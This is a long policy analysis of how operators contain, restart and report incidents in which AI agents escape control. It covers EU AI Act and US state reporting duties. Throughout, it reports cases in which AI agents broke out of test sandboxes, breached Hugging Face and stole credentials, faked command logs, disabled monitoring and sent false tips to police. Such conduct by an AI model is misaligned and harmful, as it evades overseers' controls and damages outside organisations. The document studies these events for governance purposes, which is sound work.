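| Option | What it achieves | What it costs or leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Ends its own actions | Leaves tasks half finished; sub-agents and scheduled jobs may continue; a careless restart can erase evidence |
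| Disable one tool or allow reading only | Prevents the most dangerous actions while other work continues | Fails if the agent can get the same result another way |
| Withdraw its credentials | Blocks the agent and any sub-agent using the same account | Breaks other software that shares the account; some tokens keep working until they expire |
| Cut off a data source or clear its memory | Removes false or planted information | Other systems may depend on the data; the agent loses useful notes too |
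| Undo transactions | Repairs some of the damage | Cannot recall a message someone has read; may overwrite later, legitimate changes |
| Return to an earlier version of the model, instructions or software | Removes a recent fault | The supplier may have withdrawn the old version, or it may lack a security fix |
| Move the work to people | Keeps the service going | Is slow and expensive, and the staff who knew the job may have left |

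At the workshop, Saul described the difficulty as choosing between killing an agent mid-task, rolling back a model and isolating a store of reference documents when other systems depend on all three. Stopping an agent after it has charged a customer but before it has booked the delivery creates a new problem. Companies can reduce this risk by designing tasks with safe stopping points, or at least by logging which steps the agent has finished.

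Stopping the agent completely isn't always best. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 200 payments a day, averaging €2,000, and sends one in 500 to the wrong account. Leaving it running would misdirect about €800 a day on average. Having staff make every payment instead, at ten minutes each and €30 an hour, would cost about €1,000 a day. If ten of the daily payments go to new or changed accounts, having staff approve only those would cost €50 a day and might catch most of the errors.

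That calculation assumes an accidental fault with a known rate. If a fraudster is directing the agent, the next payment could be as large as the account allows. The company should stop all payments until it can rule out an attacker, and only then consider the cheaper option.

The order of these steps also matters. For the missing €40,000, staff could withdraw the agent's permission to pay and call the bank immediately, since money is harder to recover once the recipient has moved it. They would then copy the agent's memory and logs before shutting it down, because a reset can wipe recent entries, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. If an agent is attacking someone, waiting to copy its files prolongs the harm, so the operator should cut its network access at once and freeze the environment instead of resetting it.

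Responders also have to find everything the agent started. They can search for sub-agents, scheduled jobs and new accounts, and check whether anything still uses the old credentials. The Hugging Face agents had stored stolen credentials outside their own environment, so shutting down the containers would not have secured them. Only Hugging Face could do that, by replacing them.

### Restarting safely

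The seventh practice is for operators to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. OpenAI's experience in July shows the risk of too narrow a fix. Responders repaired the internal service that agents had knocked out, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days after testing resumed.

According to Johnson, executives should, under the federal guidance, be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the relevant risks. This seems right for serious incidents, because the team that runs an agent usually has a deadline and may be too optimistic about its own repair. Executives have deadlines too, so they need evidence that they can question. Lambros argues that recovery should produce evidence of governance as well as repaired software. That evidence could be a short record of the suspected cause, the changes, the test results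 and the name of the person who approved the restart.

CoSAI recommends that organisations that control the model rebuild or retrain it from a trusted starting point. Before returning it to full use, they should test its robustness and bias and check that its performance meets set thresholds. The repair can introduce a new fault. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) lists post-incident responses, data updates and retraining among the points where things can go wrong. For example, a stricter filter might block some genuine invoices along with the malicious ones.

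A deployer can repeat the original task in an isolated copy of the system, with the same invoice and a dummy bank account. A successful repeat is weak evidence, because the agent may fail only occasionally. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent test runs, even though nobody has fixed anything, is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault appears on average once in 500 runs, an unrepaired agent would still pass 500 tests in a row 37% of the time. The deployer would need about 1,500 clean runs to bring that down to 5%, and the tests would have to resemble the conditions that caused the failure. Running that many realistic tests may be impractical for rare faults, so it is safer to add a control that limits the damage if the fault returns, such as a cap on payments to new accounts.

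The agent's memory needs a separate check for false entries. Restoring a copy from before the incident works only if staff know when the false entry appeared, and it erases everything the agent has correctly recorded since that copy was made. Deleting only the false entry preserves more but may leave behind others derived from it. For a purchasing agent, the simplest solution is probably to clear the memory and reload supplier details from the company's own records.

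The company can then restart the agent in steps. The agent might spend a few days proposing payments for people to make, then handle small payments to existing suppliers, and finally regain its full permissions. At each step the company needs a condition for stopping the agent again and somebody on duty who can stop it.

### Telling the people affected

The last three practices cover affected parties, government and the public. Later sections deal with compulsory notices, but an operator also has to decide when to warn parties it has no legal duty to warn. In CoSAI's sample chart, the communications staff handle external communications, the legal team is accountable for them, and the incident commander is consulted. Lawyers can prevent a careless admission, but they may also want to delay a warning until the facts are certain.

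Operators often wait too long to notify affected parties, and checklists can encourage the delay. In Microsoft's workflow, staff notify affected individuals and regulators in the fifth of six steps, after investigating and fixing the incident. OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare breach had a similar cause. The federal guidance also puts reporting last, but the agencies ask operators to apply all the practices throughout an incident. Operators should therefore begin contacting affected parties during the response, as soon as they know whose system the agent entered.

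Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The objection has some force, because the agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and they define a control incident by the limits the operator set. An organisation whose server an agent has entered didn't set those limits and may not know who did. It also can't insist that the operator follow the guidance, which is voluntary.

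The guidance also addresses affected parties. Its eighth practice is to coordinate with them, and its second is for operators to create channels through which outsiders can report control incidents and share information. An incident's severity also depends partly on its effect on external systems. Many of the technical controls protect outsiders too. For example, an agent that can't reach the internet can't attack anyone over it.

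An organisation whose systems an agent has entered can also use NIST's general advice on cybersecurity incidents, because from its side the event is an ordinary break-in. But that advice was not written for an intruder that belongs to a company that may be willing to help. SANS fills part of this gap with readiness questions. It asks whether an organisation's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its own customers. It also asks whether the organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could say only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Such proof matters especially to a company like Hugging Face, whose customers download the files it stores.

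Third, SANS asks whether a defender could quickly switch to computing capacity it controls if its model provider refused to handle files from the incident. Defenders increasingly use AI to analyse attacks, and a commercial model's safeguards may reject malicious code even when the victim submits it. Arranging an alternative takes time that a small organisation won't have during an incident.

Such an organisation should ask the operator to confirm that the agent and its sub-agents have stopped, list the systems, files and credentials they touched and when, and give the location of any data they copied. It should also ask for a named contact who can answer follow-up questions. The operator can send most of this before it knows why the agent acted as it did, and can mark the uncertain parts as provisional.

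## What the EU AI Act requires

An operator may have to report an incident to a regulator as well as warn the people affected. The EU's AI Act creates two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and should have no practical effect before December 2027. Article 55 already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which many commercial agents run on, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers an agent that escapes from a test.

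### What makes an incident serious

Both duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
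- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the causal test fairly broad. If a hospital's agent wrongly marks a patient as low priority and the patient dies waiting, the event would probably count as a serious incident, even though staff made the final decisions. The definition is narrower for critical infrastructure, where the disruption must be irreversible. If an agent cuts off a town's water for a day, the incident may not count, because engineers can restore the supply.

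The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The European Commission has drafted guidance on some of them. For property, the draft considers the significance of what was damaged and whether the damage is permanent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The purchasing agent's missing €40,000 would probably not qualify at a large company, particularly if the bank recovered the money, but a small supplier might consider the same loss significant. Providers first judge for themselves whether an incident qualifies, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions how they could all apply the threshold the same way.

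### High-risk systems

A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift.

Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks products already on sale, in the member state where the incident occurred. The authority can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, and a separate authority may do this work for finance or law enforcement (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). After receiving a report, the authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days.

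The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The deadline is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider can submit an incomplete report first, followed by a full one.

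The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before its investigators alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Wiping an agent's corrupted memory or installing a new model version could be such an alteration. Cutting off the agent's network access normally would not be, so this rule should not delay containment.

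Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duties of Article 73 itself. Telling the provider first is sensible because the provider may know of similar failures at other customers.

Article 26(5) also covers some risks that have not yet caused harm. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform both the provider or distributor and the authority. For example, a company that found its recruitment agent was about to reject every applicant over 50 would have to stop using it and report the risk, even if the agent had not yet rejected anyone.

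These requirements do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until those dates.

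The European Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) with a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It appears not to have issued a final version. Its page on the draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date, which the Omnibus has superseded. Companies can use the template to plan but should expect changes.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

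A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

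This duty has applied since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes a transitional period for models on the market before August 2025.

The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) does. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A provider that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The table compares the Code's deadlines for a first report with those of Article 73.

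| Outcome | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (Commitment 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

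Under the Code, reporting deadlines are counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It can include similar incidents that occur in the meantime in the same set of reports, which saves work but means that the number of reports would understate the number of incidents.

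The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the provider's response and any actions it recommends to authorities. A root-cause analysis can come later. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

The Code also states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that this makes it easier for a company to report a borderline event. However, it does not stop the AI Office from using the contents of a report to investigate.

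### Where a business agent falls

The Act has no category for agents. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, "AI agent" has no legal definition, but an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. A single incident can therefore create duties for both the company that supplied the agent and the company that trained the model, or for neither.

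| Event | High-risk duty, once it applies | General-purpose model duty, now |
|---|---|---|
| A purchasing agent sends €40,000 to the wrong account | No: purchasing is not a listed use | Probably not: the loss is unlikely to be serious enough |
| A recruitment agent rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Yes, within 15 days | Probably, if the model contributed and poses systemic risk |
| An agent managing a power grid destroys equipment and causes a lasting blackout | Yes, within 2 days | Yes, on the same condition |
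| An office assistant sends a company's confidential files to an attacker | No, unless it also has a high-risk use | Disputed: depends on whether a security breach counts |
| An agent using a small, freely downloadable model deletes a customer's records | No, unless it also has a high-risk use | No: the model is below the systemic-risk level |

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how freely it can act. A simple program that ranks CVs is therefore high-risk, even though an agent with unlimited access to a company's bank account is not. A company can also make its agent high-risk without noticing. If it uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants, it can count as the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duty to report.

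Article 55 requires a model's provider to report serious incidents. When another company deploys an agent built on that model, however, the Act does not require the deployer to tell the provider about an incident unless the system is high-risk. A provider that keeps no logs for a customer may therefore never learn that its model was involved, in which case its reporting deadline never starts. Contracts could fix this by requiring deployers to notify the provider of any incident that might count as serious under the Act.

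### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), but that does not establish whether it had to. On 20 July, OpenAI recognised what its agents had done, so the Code's reporting deadline would have been 25 July if the breach counted as a cybersecurity breach, and 4 August if it counted only as serious harm to property.

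Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because the attack arguably led to none of the harms in Article 3(49). They cite Bastians and Herbosch for this, although that paper reaches the opposite conclusion.

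The breach fits the listed harms poorly. Nobody was injured. Even if a platform for sharing AI models counts as critical infrastructure, any disruption was probably reversible, because Hugging Face had contained the activity by 13 July. Harm to property is easier to argue, because Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace stolen credentials, but the Act does not specify whether such costs count or how large they must be.

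The case for a duty to report is much stronger if a serious cybersecurity breach counts as a harm in its own right. The Commission takes this view in its guidelines for general-purpose models, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding. The Code's five-day deadline is also based on this view. Neither document can add a fifth harm to a legal definition, and only the EU's courts can settle what the definition means. OpenAI would have had trouble disputing the point after signing a code with a deadline for this kind of event. A developer that had not signed could dispute it more easily, so only one of two almost identical breaches might be reported.

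The Act may not apply to the Hugging Face breach, regardless of how much harm it caused. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development until a provider places the model or system on the market or puts it into service, and the main model in the breach was an unreleased research prototype. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to testing, and that an agent's escape hardly amounts to putting it into service (reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

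The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers must assess and reduce systemic risk from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. An unnamed Commission official, however, told Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

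The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but Article 2(8) contains no test based on effects on the market. Its exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission might argue that a test becomes real-world testing when an agent reaches another company's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial better than an accident. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not yet agreed how far the AI Office's powers extend when a developer has not finished testing a model.

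Article 2(6) separately excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. This exclusion would suit a university experiment better than a developer's test of commercial technology. OpenAI could argue that its prototype existed only for research, but the AI Office could reply that the tests informed products OpenAI sells. The AI Office's argument would be stronger if the attack had involved a model already on sale.

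Under the present text, the objection about testing seems harder to overcome than the one about cybersecurity. The AI Office might avoid both by examining whether OpenAI properly assessed and reduced its models' risks. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case about risk assessment would not depend on the definition of a serious incident, although OpenAI could still argue that the research exclusions apply.

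### What the AI Office has done

The Commission had announced no formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office opened an investigation. But a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings in December or January.

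The Commission first used its new powers in August. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that it had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes two speeches she gave in October. In the first, on 9 October, she said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other topics, whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. She did not name any company in the second speech, on 14 October.

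Euronews named the companies the same day, reporting that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc dates these requests to October and says the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The October requests may have been a second round or a continuation of the first. Either would fit the AI Office's stated approach. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the office prefers to discuss compliance with companies and uses formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

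Accounts also conflict about how many incidents OpenAI reported. Hennis wrote on 8 September that the company had filed a report about a German-language wiki that its agents had taken over and used as a message board. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Both drew on the Commission's public comments that month. Euractiv is the more reliable source here because its reporter was in direct contact with the Commission, while Hennis was writing a commentary for a training company.

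A Commission spokesperson also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Outside researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and apparently tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI responded that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. Soares says the Act required a report, but Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require one. The Hugging Face breach was the most severe of the three cases, and Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

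If the AI Office opens proceedings, it can demand access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such a request would have little effect on a prototype that OpenAI never sold and has since deactivated. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can simply say they have shut a model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until developers fix the safety problems. That would come closer to addressing the cause of the 2026 incidents.

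### Compromises and near misses

The draft guidance on Article 73 lists early warning as the first purpose of reporting, so that authorities can spot "potentially harmful patterns". A threshold based on harm works against that purpose, because authorities may learn of a dangerous pattern only after it has harmed someone.

Such a threshold can miss warning signs like those that preceded the Hugging Face breach. As OpenAI understood them at the time, none of the signs it saw between late May and early July involved a harm listed in Article 3(49), so it was not clearly required to report any of them. A short notice in May would have given the AI Office more than six weeks to ask questions before the attack.

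The threshold also misses security breaches whose consequences nobody can establish. If an agent enters a company's server and copies files, the victim may not learn for months whether anyone misused them. If a criminal had used EchoLeak to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot, the theft might not have met the definition unless it caused serious damage or violated people's rights.

The Code goes a little further than the Act. Hennis finds that three of its measures cover near misses, which signatories should consider when they identify systemic risks, reassess their safety frameworks and update their reports on each model. Developers therefore have a reason to track near misses internally. The AI Office may eventually read about some of them in those documents, but the Code does not require developers to report a near miss on its own.

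There are good reasons to keep the urgent reporting duty narrow. If a developer ran a billion agent tasks a year and a permission check stopped a harmful action in one of every 100,000, reporting each near miss would produce 10,000 reports a year. When the AI Office gained its powers in August, the unit that uses them had 36 people, according to The Next Web. That would mean about 278 reports per person from that developer alone, and staff could easily overlook the one that described a break-in. Early reports may also describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed, so each extra report gives attackers another document to steal. And because a late report can lead to a fine, companies need to know in advance which events count, and "could plausibly have caused harm" is too uncertain a test to tell them.

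These arguments are much weaker for compromises of outside systems. Unauthorised access to another organisation's server is easier to recognise than a near miss, and presumably far rarer. The EU could add such access to the harms listed in Article 3(49) and make clear that the reporting duty still applies when the agent was being tested. That would remove both main doubts about the Hugging Face breach without requiring an urgent report each time a permission check blocks an agent. Developers could report near misses periodically, as totals with a few detailed examples.

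## Reporting duties in US states, Washington and other countries

In the United States, most reporting rules for AI developers come from the states, which set a higher threshold for reporting than the EU does. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of November that no agent breakout had clearly met the three laws' shared definition of a reportable incident.

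### Three laws and one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. New York then rewrote its own RAISE Act along similar lines, through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copies the same definition. A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

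- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

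A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

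A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer whose model has a link to the state | Every frontier developer |
| Reportable events | The four above | The same | The same |
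| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe it |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
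| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| First anonymised summary due | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The Illinois column describes the bill as the state Senate passed it. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, the signed law has the same reporting deadlines and recipients.

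A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. A start-up with less revenue that trains a frontier model therefore has to report incidents but faces no civil penalty under these laws if it doesn't.

The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72 hours, so a developer cannot postpone its report by keeping an investigation open. California's period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, which gives the developer more room to argue that it was still establishing the facts.

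OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August and, if New York's law had been in force, to New York by 15 August. But none of the three laws requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent harmed, so OpenAI could have met every deadline and still left Services Australia uninformed until 10 September.

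The reports can also be very short. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and their reporting forms also cover whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers do not have to identify the model version, the agent's permissions or the people affected, or say whether the agent is still running. An emergency office would probably have to call the company before it could respond effectively. New York and Illinois require large developers to register three contacts, so an office there will know whom to call.

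### Testing the definition on the 2026 cases

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the harm was not severe enough. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

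KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds a second reason, that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion. It applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking.

An event of the fourth kind can be reportable before anyone is harmed, as Sidhu and colleagues observe. In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR found that some of the agents had faked records of their own commands, which looks like a deceptive technique against monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the fakes were small tests, or that they did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law does not specify how much greater the risk must be. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the breach came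 closer to the reporting threshold than one might expect when nobody was injured.

The other cases fail for different reasons.

| Case | Closest kind of incident | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal; Gemini and three companies | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| False tip to Philadelphia police; 20 visa forms | Deception | The false information went to outsiders, not the developer |
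| UK AI Security Institute's test | Deception | The fake accounts targeted a project's maintainer, not the developer |
| OpenAI agents that disabled monitoring | Deception | Possibly nothing, depending on whether they deceived OpenAI and how far the risk rose |

The last case is the strongest candidate for a reportable incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) gives the state's account that OpenAI had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the reports are confidential.

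That confidentiality makes compliance hard to judge. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the first anonymised summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred or nobody reported any.

The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow definition by saying that the state never meant to collect every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A phishing attack on a developer's payroll department does have little to do with frontier AI. But a developer's own agents breaking into another company is much closer to what the law was for, and the definition covers that less readily than a minor injury. If a frontier model escaped control and moved a warehouse robot that broke someone's finger, the developer would have to tell the state. If the model instead destroyed $900 million of data without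 hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the deception clause applied.

### California's lawsuit

California instead sued OpenAI under older laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance statute, neither of which requires a critical safety incident.

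Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He argues that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled, yet ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since.

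Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Four hundred such penalties would equal the $1 million maximum for one unreported incident under SB 53, so the court orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

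The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested the allegation yet, and the 80 may include trivial events. The state learned of them through an investigation in which Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to demand records. A lawsuit is also a slow way to collect safety information, since this one came four months after the attack.

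### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during model development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company proposes defining such an incident as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

This would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would also cover some near misses, because the conduct need only be capable of causing a compromise. It would not cover the Philadelphia tip or the visa forms, because the models used public forms and bypassed nothing. Nor would it cover an agent that knocked a hospital's booking system offline without exposing any data. Extending it to damage to, or disruption of, an outsider's systems would cover the hospital case with little downside.

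From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. The department has no such duty for "critical safety incident", the definition that determines which events those companies must report. New York's law allows for broader changes, because its new office can recommend amendments to the act and consider further reporting requirements by regulation, including information about what a developer did after an incident.

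*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Agencies can improve forms and procedures, but they probably can't add a fifth kind of incident unless the legislature acts.

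### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

Fischer and Presta find that no federal statute clearly requires a developer to report that an agent has broken out. The main federal anti-hacking law punishes intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to prove when no person directed the agent. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Fischer and Presta treat the accord as part of the industry's self-governance.

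The White House went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for AI labs to notify federal officials of breaches, hacks and other incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the task force's interest extends beyond control incidents, the focus of the voluntary federal practices published the next day.

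Michael's assignment does not seem to have produced a binding duty by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta still described US requirements as resting largely on state rules. Until it does, "immediately" has no fixed meaning. The Philadelphia police objected to the delay in being told about Anthropic's false tip, but a company could argue that notifying them nine days after discovering it was prompt, since the event had harmed nobody. A usable rule would have to specify when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, which events count and which office receives the reports.

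The federal process could also replace some state reporting. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own, although New York would still require copies. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. A single federal report would spare developers from filing the same facts three times. If Michael's process covered breaches of outside systems, it would also collect reports of the events that the states' definition leaves out.

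### Who has no duty to report

The state laws place the reporting duty on whoever trained the model. A company that deploys a purchasing agent doesn't have to report under any of them if the agent sends €40,000 to the wrong account or breaks into a supplier's server. A business that adapts another developer's frontier model is also exempt unless its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a computing threshold is the wrong test for agents. A less powerful model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a frontier model that only answers questions. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people deploy it. By their account, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and about half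 of downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

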